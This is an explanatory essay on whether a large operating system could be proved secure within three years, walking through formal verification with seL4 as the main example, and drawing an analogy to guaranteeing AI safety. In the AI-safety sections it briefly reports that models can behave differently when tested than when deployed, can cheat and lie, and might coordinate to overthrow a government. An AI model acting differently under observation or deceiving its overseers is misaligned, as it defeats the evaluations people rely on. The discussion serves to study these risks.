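# Can a Large Operating System Be Made Provably Secure in Three Years, and What Follows for AI Safety on a Deadline?

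## The three-year task and the argument that it cannot be done

An operating system, such as Linux, Windows or macOS, is the software that runs a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Every other program on the machine depends on it, so whoever takes control of the operating system also controls the files, the passwords, the camera and the network connection. Computer security, the field that tries to prevent this, still works largely by fixing flaws after someone finds them. The vendor publishes a correction, and users install it.

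A thought experiment asks whether a team could do better than repair. The team has three years to produce a large operating system that the most capable attackers in the world cannot break, and on the last day it must know that it has succeeded. The argument below concludes that the task is infeasible. It interests people who work on AI safety because the same reasoning seems to apply to their problem. If nobody can guarantee that an operating system will be secure by a given date, it is hard to see how anybody could guarantee that a very capable AI system will be safe by one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogues on the "security mindset" made this comparison familiar.

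### A laptop as the example

The kernel of the Linux operating system is the part that runs with full privileges. It can read and write any memory on the machine, and it keeps programs apart, so that a game cannot read the passwords in the browser. Drivers are the code that operates particular devices, such as the Wi-Fi card or the graphics chip. Most Linux drivers run inside the kernel with the same full privileges, so a mistake in the code for an obscure webcam can do as much damage as a mistake in the code that manages memory.

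A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security rule, and an exploit is a working way of using it. For example, a Wi-Fi driver is vulnerable if it sets aside 2,000 bytes for each incoming packet and copies the packet in without checking its length. A nearby attacker can send a packet of 2,400 bytes, and the last 400 will overwrite whatever lies next in memory. If the overwritten bytes include the address of the code that the kernel will run next, the attacker can make the kernel run instructions of the attacker's choosing. A packet that does this reliably is an exploit. Modern kernels make this harder in several ways, and real exploits often use two or three flaws in succession, but they are still routinely in the news. One headline accompanying Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* is about a working exploit for a Linux kernel flaw that became public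 before any fix existed. It allowed "local privilege escalation", in which a program with an ordinary user's rights gains rights it should not have. Another headline is about a flaw that could let code inside a virtual machine escape to the computer hosting it.

The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach: network packets, web pages, files, USB devices, and the requests that programs make to the kernel. System owners often do not know how large theirs is. In ACM Queue, the network-security consultant Thomas Wadlow describes telling a client that its firewall in Switzerland was terrible. Nobody in the room knew about the firewall, which had come with a merger the year before.

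A threat model is the stated list of what an adversary can see, control and spend. Wadlow's rough version covers skill, motivation and opportunity, and he thinks an attacker with enough of all three can penetrate any computer system. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software whose failure would defeat the security of the whole machine. On the laptop it includes the kernel and its drivers, the processor, the firmware (small programs, stored in the machine's chips, that start it up) and the service that delivers updates. A word processor is outside the base, provided the kernel confines it properly. The post *part 1 direct help with ai info and computer security* lists hardware, firmware, operating systems and user behaviour as separate levels at which computers are vulnerable, so rewriting the entire operating system would address only one of the four.

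### How large present operating systems are

The Linux kernel's source code had 41,605,120 lines at the start of November 2026, by the count in Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. Of these, 31,417,938 were code and the rest were comments and blank lines. Linux began 35 years earlier with about 10,000 lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today*.

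Counts of the Linux kernel's size differ. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports that the kernel had passed 40 million lines by early 2025, double its size in 2015. Michael Larabel of Phoronix counted 39.9 million in a later version, 7.1, according to Highload's *Скільки рядків коду в Linux?*. Presumably the two counts include different files. The Highload article also puts Windows 11 at about 100 million lines, without giving a source. That figure includes the graphical shell and cloud components, so it is not directly comparable with a count of the Linux kernel alone.

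Drivers make up much of the bulk. According to Highload, the driver for AMD's Radeon graphics chips alone has passed six million lines. A given laptop loads only the modules its hardware needs, so the kernel code an attacker can reach on one machine is far smaller than the total. This helps the team less than one might hope, because a general-purpose system also has to run on other people's machines. IlSoftware.it's *Il kernel Linux sfiora 40 milioni di righe* points to little-used and legacy drivers, and to old code that nobody has reviewed thoroughly, as places where vulnerabilities can surface.

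Linux would also keep changing during the three years. Developers made 19,671 commits (single recorded changes) during the merge window for version 7.4, the period of usually two weeks in which maintainers accept new work. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* gives a typical figure of 13,000 to 14,000 or less for earlier windows and attributes much of the rise to AI tools, which now find bugs and write patches faster than maintainers can comfortably review them. The kernel grew by about 456,000 lines of code over that window, net of deletions, while the whole of seL4, the best-known kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has about 10,000. Linux would add about seven million lines in three years even at the older rate, reported by Tom's Hardware, of some 400,000 every two months. A team that wanted to prove anything about Linux would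 therefore have to freeze a version on the first day and accept that users of that version would go without support for newer hardware.

### The exact terms

Five terms define the task, and the answer is sensitive to every one of them.

The system is large and general-purpose. It runs programs that its makers have never seen, on hardware from many manufacturers, and does for its users what Linux or Windows does now. The team may start from existing code or write its own. It may not meet the goal by leaving out networking, graphics or the ability to install software.

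The adversary is a leading state intelligence service or a hypothetical attacker more skilled than any human. It has the source code and identical laptops to practise on. It can send the target laptop any network traffic and run its own program there with an ordinary user's rights. The threat model excludes theft of the machine and coercion of its owner, since no operating system could prevent them.

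The team must guarantee the operating system's security, not just improve it as an ordinary project would. A security guarantee is a justified claim that no attack within the stated threat model succeeds. Let P be the operating system, S the specification (an exact statement of what P must and must not do) and M the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The claim is then that P still satisfies S under every attack *a* in M. A record of failed attacks, however long, is not a guarantee, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

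The deadline is three years, and it applies to the justification as well as to the code.

A normal vendor can correct flaws after release, but in this task the first successful attack counts as failure, even if the flaw is patched later. This condition comes from the comparison with AI, where the worry is about a "first critical try", the first use of an AI system so capable that nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

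Under these definitions, "unhackable" can have an absolute or a relative meaning. The absolute meaning drops M and covers every attack that anyone might ever devise, including physical attacks and attacks that exploit people. Wadlow objects to this usage. He counts "impenetrable" among the absolute words that make consultants money, and recommends asking "Safe enough from whom?" instead. The relative meaning keeps both S and M. For example, suppose a wall thermometer runs a program stored in read-only memory and accepts no input except the temperature. It can be unhackable for the task of displaying the temperature and against an attacker on the internet, because nothing that attacker controls reaches it. An attacker with a screwdriver falls under a different M. The three-year task uses the relative meaning throughout, and it is difficult because its M is very large and its S has to describe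 a whole laptop.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. Against the most capable adversary, one usable flaw is enough.
2. Testing cannot show that no flaw is left, so a guarantee needs a proof.
3. A proof covers only what it models.
4. Proving a large operating system secure takes longer than three years.
5. So nobody can have the guarantee by the date.
6. Making AI safe is at least as hard on each of these counts, so nobody can guarantee that by a date either.

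The conclusion in step 5 depends on the claim about time. If a guarantee needs a proof and the proof takes longer than three years, the team fails regardless of what one thinks about models. The limit on what proofs cover is a separate obstacle that would remain even if the team had thirty years.

Security specialists largely agree that a single flaw can be enough. The National Academies warn in *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) that a tiny vulnerability in a seemingly unimportant subsystem can completely compromise a system if it is "poorly architected". A better design divides functions into partitions, so that a fault in one does not affect the others. The Wi-Fi flaw described earlier is fatal because the driver runs with the kernel's privileges. If the same driver ran as a confined program, the attacker would gain control of the Wi-Fi card but need a further flaw to gain the rest of the system.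 "One usable flaw" is therefore best read as one usable path from the attack surface to the thing worth protecting. Good architecture reduces the number of paths, but the defender still has to close all of them because the attacker needs only one.

Testing cannot provide the guarantee because there are too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need some 10^22 years. What a kernel does also depends on earlier events and on the timing of simultaneous ones, and the National Academies give both as reasons why extrapolation from even the most carefully chosen test cases is unreliable. Makers of ordinary products use random samples to estimate how often a product will fail. If n randomly chosen trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because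 (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or 0.05. But this bound holds only for inputs that arrive in the same random way as the trials did, and an attacker who has read the source code and found the one input in 10^19 that triggers a flaw will send that input deliberately.

Software teams often report coverage, the share of their code that tests execute at least once. *Security Mindset*, a post that applies lessons from two decades of software security failures to AI, says that teams sometimes reach 95% through heroic effort, and that this is still well short of formal assurance. In a kernel with 31.4 million lines of code, the other 5% would be about 1.6 million lines that no test had run.

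The step from "testing is not enough" to "only a proof will do" is a little weaker. Cryptographers rely every day on ciphers that nobody has proved unbreakable. Bruce Schneier, quoted in *ai safety mindset*, says that anyone can design an algorithm that he himself cannot break, and that only years of analysis by the best people in the field can show that others cannot break it either. Such analysis can justify confidence in a cipher without a proof. But it is of little use to the team, because it takes years after the design is finished and is applied to designs only a few pages long. It also provides a weaker guarantee than the task requires.

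Proof here means formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, so if the model leaves out how long instructions take, the proof doesn't cover attacks that measure time. Leaks through physical or timing effects that the specification doesn't describe are called side channels. They became notorious in 2018 with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of common processors. A commenter in the discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* reports having then spent a fair amount of time on how to prove a piece of software free of such leaks, even assuming that the processor and operating system below it were free of them, and having got "mostly nowhere". This is only one person's experience, but the National Academies also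 say that side channels in modern processors make secure development harder, and that writing security specifications is itself difficult.

Unlike the earlier premises, the claim that the work takes longer than three years is an empirical estimate of labour, which better tools could overturn. The sizes given above make it plausible but do not establish it. The same is true of a related estimate, in a summary of *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that protecting an AI company's models against top state attackers (level 5 on RAND's scale of security levels) could take five years of research and development.

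### From the operating system to AI

Several published arguments resemble the last step, though they are looser than the numbered version. The closest is a remark by Nicholas Carlini, who researches attacks on machine-learning systems, quoted in Willison (2024). Carlini was speaking to people who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. He said his own field had a very simple objective, to make an image classifier give the right label even when an adversary has altered the picture, and that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on it in ten years and made very limited progress. "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," he said. maraoz argues similarly in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, moving from cases in which software did not do what its developers meant to the prospect of a superintelligence built by the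 same methods.

Examining the premises one at a time gives some support to the "at least as hard" claim. Testing looks less reliable for AI than for an operating system. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), in its analogies with cybersecurity, notes that a rogue model can act differently in test and real environments, whereas a kernel does not change its behavior because it is being tested. The same paper holds that formal methods are essential wherever failure can be catastrophic. But specification also looks harder for AI, because nobody can yet state what a very capable system must never do as exactly as we can state that a program must not read another program's memory.

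People close to the work do not claim to have a guarantee either. Origo's *Négy módszer az ellen, hogy az AI elpusztítsa az emberiséget* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who holds a senior safety post at the AI company Anthropic, sees no ready way to guarantee that a future superintelligence would operate safely. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) is a set of lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The host says in summary that none of the available remedies for models that cheat and lie is yet dependable, and that a swarm of AI models could attempt to overthrow a government as early as the following year.

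None of this proves the premise. Calling one problem "at least as hard" as the other assumes that the two can be placed on a common scale and must meet the same standard. An operating system faces outside attackers whatever its makers do, but an AI system that really shared its developers' aims would not try to get around them. A Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts extinction lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book leaves open.

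### Three senses of "infeasible"

People who say the task cannot be done may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

They may mean that a guarantee is impossible in principle. *Security Mindset* has a section headed "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible", and appeals to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem generalises this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, including security properties. These results rule out a universal checker that answers correctly for every program, but they leave room for a proof about one particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind, and seL4 shows that such proofs exist. On this reading, the claim of infeasibility is false for any guarantee with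 a stated specification and threat model, and true only of "unhackable" as an absolute, where there is no stated M to prove anything about.

They may mean that the team cannot finish in time, which is the claim in step 5. Whether that is true depends on the number of lines, the labour per line, how much of the work can be done in parallel, and the tools, so it could be true in one year and false a few years later.

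Or they may mean that nobody could tell, at the deadline, whether the team had succeeded. Suppose the team delivers a system that has no usable flaw, but the proof is incomplete. No measurement could then show that the system was secure. The National Academies find few measures of security that are reliable, quantifiable and repeatable. They contrast software with a rope, whose strength an engineer can predict from a model and confirm by pulling on it. A writer on the security blog of CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, conjectured that dice would be cheaper than products that claim to measure security, and about as useful, after finding that the products disagreed on what to measure.

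The absence of break-ins is weak evidence that a system is secure. Wadlow compares it to a car with a steering-wheel lock that nobody stole last week. The lock may have worked, or no thief may have come by. The evidence is even weaker when the adversary is a top-tier one such as an intelligence service, which will keep quiet about any flaw it finds. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is flawless, and a 90% chance of hearing nothing before the deadline if a flaw does exist, then hearing nothing for three years raises the 10% to only about 11%.

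### What changes when one term gives way

Whether there is a second attempt makes the largest difference to the AI half of the argument, and many of the people who reject its conclusion are rejecting the assumption that there won't be one. *nicholas decker in hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an argument that alignment is like aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash and improves by fixing one cause after another. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who debates the question in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, expects humanity to have plenty of opportunities to learn from security failures and respond. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that detection matters more than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. These arguments don't show that anyone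 could supply the guarantee by the deadline, but if they are right, nobody needs it by then, and its being out of reach matters much less.

A permitted failure rate, such as no more than one laptop in a thousand broken into each year, is a sensible compromise for parts that wear out at random, because their failures are largely independent and average out over many units. But the National Academies describe cyber risk as non-stochastic and full of hidden correlations, such as a component that thousands of products share. A million laptops with the same kernel have the same flaw, and an exploit that works on one will probably work on most of the rest. The number broken into each year would then tend to be close to zero or close to a million, depending on whether somebody has found the flaw and wants to use it. A failure rate becomes meaningful again only if something limits the spread, such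 as real differences between machines or patches that arrive faster than the attack, and relying on patches reintroduces the second attempt.

The task would be much more like ordinary work if the attacker were weaker. Wadlow observes that in most successful intrusions either the barriers were very low or the motivation was very high, so raising the barriers defeats a great many people. *What can we learn from insecure domains?* asks why so many error-prone and insecure systems keep working even though clever people have a financial incentive to attack them. Part of the answer may be that few attackers combine the skill, the motive and the opportunity. But the task specifies an adversary that has all three, and a system's good record against past attackers is poor evidence that it would withstand such an adversary.

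A smaller system changes the answer most for operating systems. A machine-checked proof is feasible at around ten thousand lines of code, as seL4 demonstrates, and the National Academies note that industry now uses formal methods for very specific applications. But the owner of the laptop would still want a browser, a graphics driver and a Wi-Fi card, which all lie outside a kernel of that size. Proving a few thousand small pieces and joining them would not be enough either. The team would need rules for deriving a guarantee for the whole from the guarantees for the parts, and according to the National Academies there is as yet "no comprehensive science of safe composition" to supply them.

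## What a security proof establishes

The second premise is that testing cannot rule out remaining flaws, so a guarantee needs a proof. One practical reason is that a kernel has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. There is also a logical limit on what any observation can show about security, and it applies to records of break-ins as much as to tests.

### Why failed attacks do not add up

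Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that calling a system secure is a claim about the future, namely that nobody will ever break into it. One successful attack refutes that claim and proves the opposite one, that somebody will. No number of years without a successful attack can prove or refute either claim, because the attack may still come. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that such passwords are secure, or refute somebody who predicts that an attacker will one day guess his.

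The asymmetry disappears if the claim is limited to a fixed period. "Nobody will break into this laptop before 2030" will turn out true or false by a known date. This doesn't help the team, because it has to justify its claim on the day of delivery, when the period has only begun. Its claim is also stronger than a prediction, because a security guarantee means that no attack within the threat model *can* succeed. Herley points out that we can never observe that something cannot happen.

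Herley mainly targets a different kind of claim, that some measure is necessary for security, such as "if you don't change your password regularly, you are not secure". Refuting such a claim would require a system that is secure without the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Premise 2 is about what the team can justify, although it looks like a claim that proof is necessary for security. If it did mean that only proved systems are secure, Herley's argument would count against it. An unproved system may well have no flaw, but the team would not have sufficient grounds for saying so.

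Security proofs still depend partly on observation. Herley argues that a proof applies to real events only with an assumption about how its formal statements correspond to reality. His example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security proof assumes that a certain computation is too hard for any attacker. If that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will expose the mistake. A proof therefore replaces the vague claim that nothing will go wrong with the definite claim that no attack will succeed as long as the listed assumptions hold.

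### A proof about seven lines of code

The Wi-Fi driver described earlier set aside 2,000 bytes for each packet and copied the packet in without checking its length. The routine below checks the length. It copies a message `src` of `n` bytes into a 2,000-byte buffer `buf`, whose positions run from 0 to 1,999.

```
copy(src, n, buf):
    if n > 2000: return "too long"
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        buf[i] = src[i]
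        i = i + 1
    return "done"
```

The precondition is what must be true before the routine runs: `n` is a non-negative whole number, `src` has `n` readable bytes, `buf` has 2,000 writable bytes, and the two areas do not overlap. The postcondition is what must be true afterwards: if `n` is at most 2,000, the first `n` bytes of `buf` equal the message; if `n` is larger, the routine has copied nothing; and in both cases no memory outside `buf` has changed. Logicians write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds after it.

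The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that *i* ≤ *n* ≤ 2,000, that the first *i* bytes of the buffer match the message, and that nothing outside the buffer has changed.

- It holds at the start, because *i* is 0 and the first line has already turned away any message with *n* > 2,000.
- It survives each repetition. The body of the loop runs only if *i* < *n*, and *n* is at most 2,000, so *i* is at most 1,999 and the byte lands inside the buffer. Afterwards *i* is one larger and still at most *n*.
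- The loop must stop, since *n* − *i* falls by one each time and cannot go below zero. When it stops, *i* equals *n*, and the invariant then says that the whole message is in place.

The second step rules out overflow for every input because it doesn't use the value of *n* or the content of the message. There are 2^16,000 (about 10^4,816) possible messages of exactly 2,000 bytes, and the argument covers all of them, as well as every shorter or longer message.

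Without the routine's length check, the proof fails at its first step, because nothing establishes *n* ≤ 2,000. The programmer must either restore the check or add *n* ≤ 2,000 to the precondition and prove that every piece of code that calls the routine satisfies it. A subtler mistake is to store the length as a signed 32-bit number, which can be negative, and to replace the loop with a library function that treats the length as unsigned. A length of −1 passes the check, since −1 is not greater than 2,000, and on a 32-bit machine the library function then tries to copy 4,294,967,295 bytes. Testing lengths of 0, 1,999, 2,000, 2,001 and 2,400 will miss this, but attempting a complete proof will expose it, because the precondition requires *n* to be non-negative. The programmer has to prove that every caller meets that requirement, and the proof will fail for a driver that takes the length unchecked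 from a packet.

### Refinement: the code does only what the specification allows

A kernel that never overflows a buffer could still hand one program's passwords to another. To rule this out, the team has to say what the kernel should do and then prove that the code does that and nothing else. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. A concrete system C refines an abstract one A if A allows every behaviour of C, or in symbols

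behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A).

The abstract system may leave choices open. For example, a specification may let the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready to run or let the processor idle. Code that always picks the ready program with the highest priority refines this specification, because the specification allows every pick it makes. Code that sometimes picks a program that has already ended doesn't refine it, because that program isn't ready to run.

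Nobody can list all the behaviours of a kernel, so the proof goes step by step. It needs a relation R that says when an abstract state σ and a concrete state *s* describe the same situation. Then it shows that

if R(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, *s*′).

Whenever the code and the specification are in corresponding states and the code takes a step, the specification can take a step to a state that corresponds to the code's new one. If the initial states correspond, then by induction the specification can match the code step by step through a run of any length. This technique is called forward simulation, and it lets people reason about the short specification and apply the results to the long program.

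Not every security property carries over in this way. Suppose a specification lets a call return any number, and the code returns the digits of somebody's password. The code still refines the specification, but it has leaked the password. A leak shows up only when one compares two runs and finds that what a user sees depends on a secret.

### Noninterference: secrets make no visible difference

Noninterference is the property that makes this comparison exact. Write *s* ~ *t* if the states *s* and *t* look alike to a user with low privileges, that is, if they differ only in things this user has no right to know. A system satisfies noninterference if

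*s* ~ *t*, *s* → *s*′ and *t* → *t*′ together imply *s*′ ~ *t*′,

where both arrows stand for the same action. Two states that look alike to the user still look alike after any step. By induction they look alike after any number of steps, so the user can never work out which of the two was the real one.

This demands more than a ban on reading other programs' memory. *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that secrets can still leak under such a ban. Suppose an attacker controls a game with network access and has tampered with a password manager that has none. The kernel keeps one common pool of free memory. The password manager takes everything left in the pool if the first bit of the password is 1, and takes nothing if it is 0. The game then requests some memory and learns the bit from whether the kernel refuses. Neither program has read the other's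 data, and they can repeat the process for every bit. Security researchers call this a covert storage channel. In the formula's terms, the two starting states differ only in the password and look alike to the game, but after the request only one contains a refusal.

A proof of noninterference must rule out every such channel in the kernel's state. It must also account for the arbitrary number from the previous example. For the proof to hold for the code as well as the specification, the specification must not leave open any choice whose outcome the low-privilege user can see.

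### seL4 from specification to C code

Attempts to prove a whole kernel correct go back to the 1970s. One project, the Provably Secure Operating System, concentrated on design and never completed any substantial proofs about code. Another, UCLA Secure Unix, finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) recount both projects in *seL4* and then describe what they believed to be the first complete proof of this kind for a general-purpose kernel.

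seL4 is a microkernel. It provides memory protection, threads, message passing between programs and control over access rights, and it leaves everything else, including device drivers, to programs outside. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in 2009. The team described it at three levels of detail and connected them by two refinement proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write the argument in such a tool, and the tool checks every step.

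The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, including the exact binary format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it. Its scheduler, described above, may pick any program that is ready.

The executable specification describes how the system works, including its data structures and algorithms. At this level, the scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority. The developers wrote the specification as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They could run ordinary programs on the prototype in a simulator before any proof existed.

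The C code is the kernel that people use. The developers wrote it by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a lot of supporting code that would also have required a proof. The team also had to define in logic what C programs mean, down to the layout of bytes in memory.

The first proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the second shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

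Most of the work went into invariants like the one in the toy proof, but much harder. The kernel keeps some of its records in doubly linked lists, in which each record points to the next and the previous one. It is easy to state that all these pointers match, but any code that changes a pointer could make that false, so the team had to show that no code in the kernel does. The paper reports more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

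The proof models threats through its description of user programs, which can change any memory open to them in any way and make any kernel call with any arguments. This description covers every program that could run on the machine, including faulty and malicious ones, so the proof can cover every attack *a* in M, in the notation of the three-year task, without listing them. If the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly, no user program can therefore crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with an overlong message.

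The project also provides a rough comparison between testing and proof. Student projects that used the kernel, and work on moving it to another processor, uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification had properly begun. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. For example, one check for a pending interrupt tested for the wrong value. The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, because nobody had yet tried to test the kernel as thoroughly as possible.

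A proof also has a definite end. In Isabelle, a user can write "sorry" in place of any part of an argument they want to postpone. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the team removed the last "sorry" from seL4's correctness proof on 29 July 2009, which finished the project. A team with a complete proof could therefore tell on the last day that it had succeeded, at least for what the proof covers, contrary to the objection that nobody could.

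### Down to the binary and up to security

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, which a compiler must still translate into the binary that the processor executes. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may contain bugs or interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes tools that remove this risk by checking GCC's output, without proving anything about GCC itself. According to microkerneldude, the tools convert both the C code and the binary into a common representation of control flow, and automatic solvers then show that the two agree. Because the solvers work outside Isabelle, the result is not, strictly speaking, a single Isabelle theorem, but one no longer has to trust the compiler or the linker.

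Another gap is that the specification itself may be wrong. The abstract specification is long and technical, about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. The same group therefore proved that the specification has general security properties, which refinement extends to the code.

Integrity means that no program can change data without authorisation. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that each grant a particular right to a particular object, such as the right to write to one page of memory. The integrity theorem shows that the kernel enforces these rights whatever the programs do. A related result, authority confinement, limits how rights can spread from one program to another. The theorem doesn't protect against mistakes in assigning the rights, such as giving a game write access to a password manager's memory. A further proof therefore covers a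 program that sets up the access rights from a written description when the machine starts.

Confidentiality is noninterference applied to the kernel. On 32-bit Arm processors, the proof includes freedom from covert storage channels. The kernel's design helps because the kernel hands all free memory to the first user program at start-up, and a program must supply memory from its own share for anything the kernel stores on its behalf (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). The common pool in the example above therefore doesn't exist unless somebody builds one outside the kernel. However, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that confidentiality holds only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate turns, and not between every pair of programs. The theorem also covers only the state that the model describes, and the model leaves out time.

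The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, though this is the project's own account. The Foundation also says that defects have turned up in every class of code that the proofs leave out. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* lists one, in cache operations that the proof assumes to be correct, that could crash even verified configurations.

### How much work it was

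The 2009 paper gives sizes and labour for each part. A person-year is one person's work for a year.

| Part | Size | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from the Haskell | 3 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines | about 2 person-months |
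| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |
| Tools, language models and libraries | most of the remaining 35,000 lines | about 9 person-years |

The full proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years including design, documentation and programming. The group also notes that the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, because the other 1,200 were start-up code. That is roughly 27 lines of proof per verified line of C, and 375 verified lines per person-year of proof work.

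Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of similar size to take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, because the tools would already exist. They also compared their costs with those of conventional certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. By an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, certifying seL4 this way would have cost $87 million and provided less assurance than the proof.

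The effort a change requires varies widely. One new kernel call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and Heiser puts the proof base in 2026 at well over a million. The kernel itself had barely grown, to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines. Most of the new material covers additional properties, features and processors.

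### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

The halting problem and its generalisation, Rice's theorem, came up earlier as grounds for calling such proofs impossible. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will write outside its buffers. To see why, suppose a checker D could. For any program *p* and input *x*, build a program *q* that simulates *p* on *x* without overflowing a buffer and then, if the simulation ends, writes past the end of one. Then *q* overflows exactly if *p* halts on *x*, so running D on *q* would tell us whether *p* halts on *x*. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so D cannot exist.

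But a proof about one program doesn't need D, as the copying routine shows. seL4's developers likewise proved that every kernel call terminates, which would be impossible if the halting problem applied to each program separately. They found the argument themselves, with much work, and Isabelle only had to check that each step followed from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which a computer can always do.

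The seL4 team also had the advantage of writing the program themselves. The C code contains no `goto` statements or calls through function pointers, which make it harder to tell what will run next. While kernel code runs, it checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. Such restrictions used to slow kernels severely, and the UCLA project found that the simplifications it needed made its kernel ten times slower. In 2009 seL4 could pass a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related kernel with hand-written assembly code. The fast route for messages had not yet been verified then, but the proof covered it by 2014.

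By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent and sufficiently expressive proof system leaves some true statements unproved, including statements that certain programs are safe. This could in principle be a problem for a team that has to prove something about code it did not write, such as a frozen version of Linux. But a team that writes its own code can replace a routine it cannot prove safe with a simpler one. In practice, Linux is hard to verify because nobody wrote it with a proof in mind.

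### CertiKOS and CompCert

seL4 is not an isolated case. CertiKOS, a kernel that Zhong Shao's group at Yale University published in 2016, has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code. Its developers divided it into many thin layers and proved each against the specification of the layer below, which lets them reuse a finished layer without looking inside it again. Their proof also covers several processor cores at work in the kernel at the same time, which seL4's still doesn't. The two kernels are of similar size, so CertiKOS confirms that such proofs are possible at this scale without extending the scale.

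CompCert is a compiler for C, and its correctness theorem is again a form of refinement: the compiled program does only what the source program allows. seL4's tools check one compiled kernel at a time, whereas CompCert's proof covers every program that the compiler accepts. *The HACMS program*, an article about a US defence research programme on formal methods, recounts how *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* tested CompCert and other compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. The tests exposed 325 bugs in various compilers. The few in CompCert were in its front end, which had not yet been verified, and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. Such testing can't prove the compiler correct, but it could easily have refuted the claim, which makes it worthwhile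 evidence in Herley's terms.

### What the seL4 proofs cover today

A proof about seL4 applies to a particular configuration of processor, board and options. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results. The Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports the binary proof for RISC-V, an open processor design.

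| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes, without the fast route for messages | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Small differences in hardware or configuration can change which proofs apply. The entry for 32-bit Arm describes one board, the Sabre Lite, with floating-point support switched off. For another board with the same type of processor but floating-point support switched on, the Foundation lists only the proof that the C code meets its specification. A version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical real-time tasks received that proof on RISC-V in 2026, and the developers are now moving it to 64-bit Arm.

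A laptop with an Intel or AMD processor is in the last row, where the Foundation lists neither integrity nor confidentiality. According to Heiser, the proofs also apply only to a kernel that runs on a single processor core, and laptops have several. None of the verified configurations accounts for the start-up code or the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device such as the Wi-Fi card can reach.

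## What a security proof leaves open

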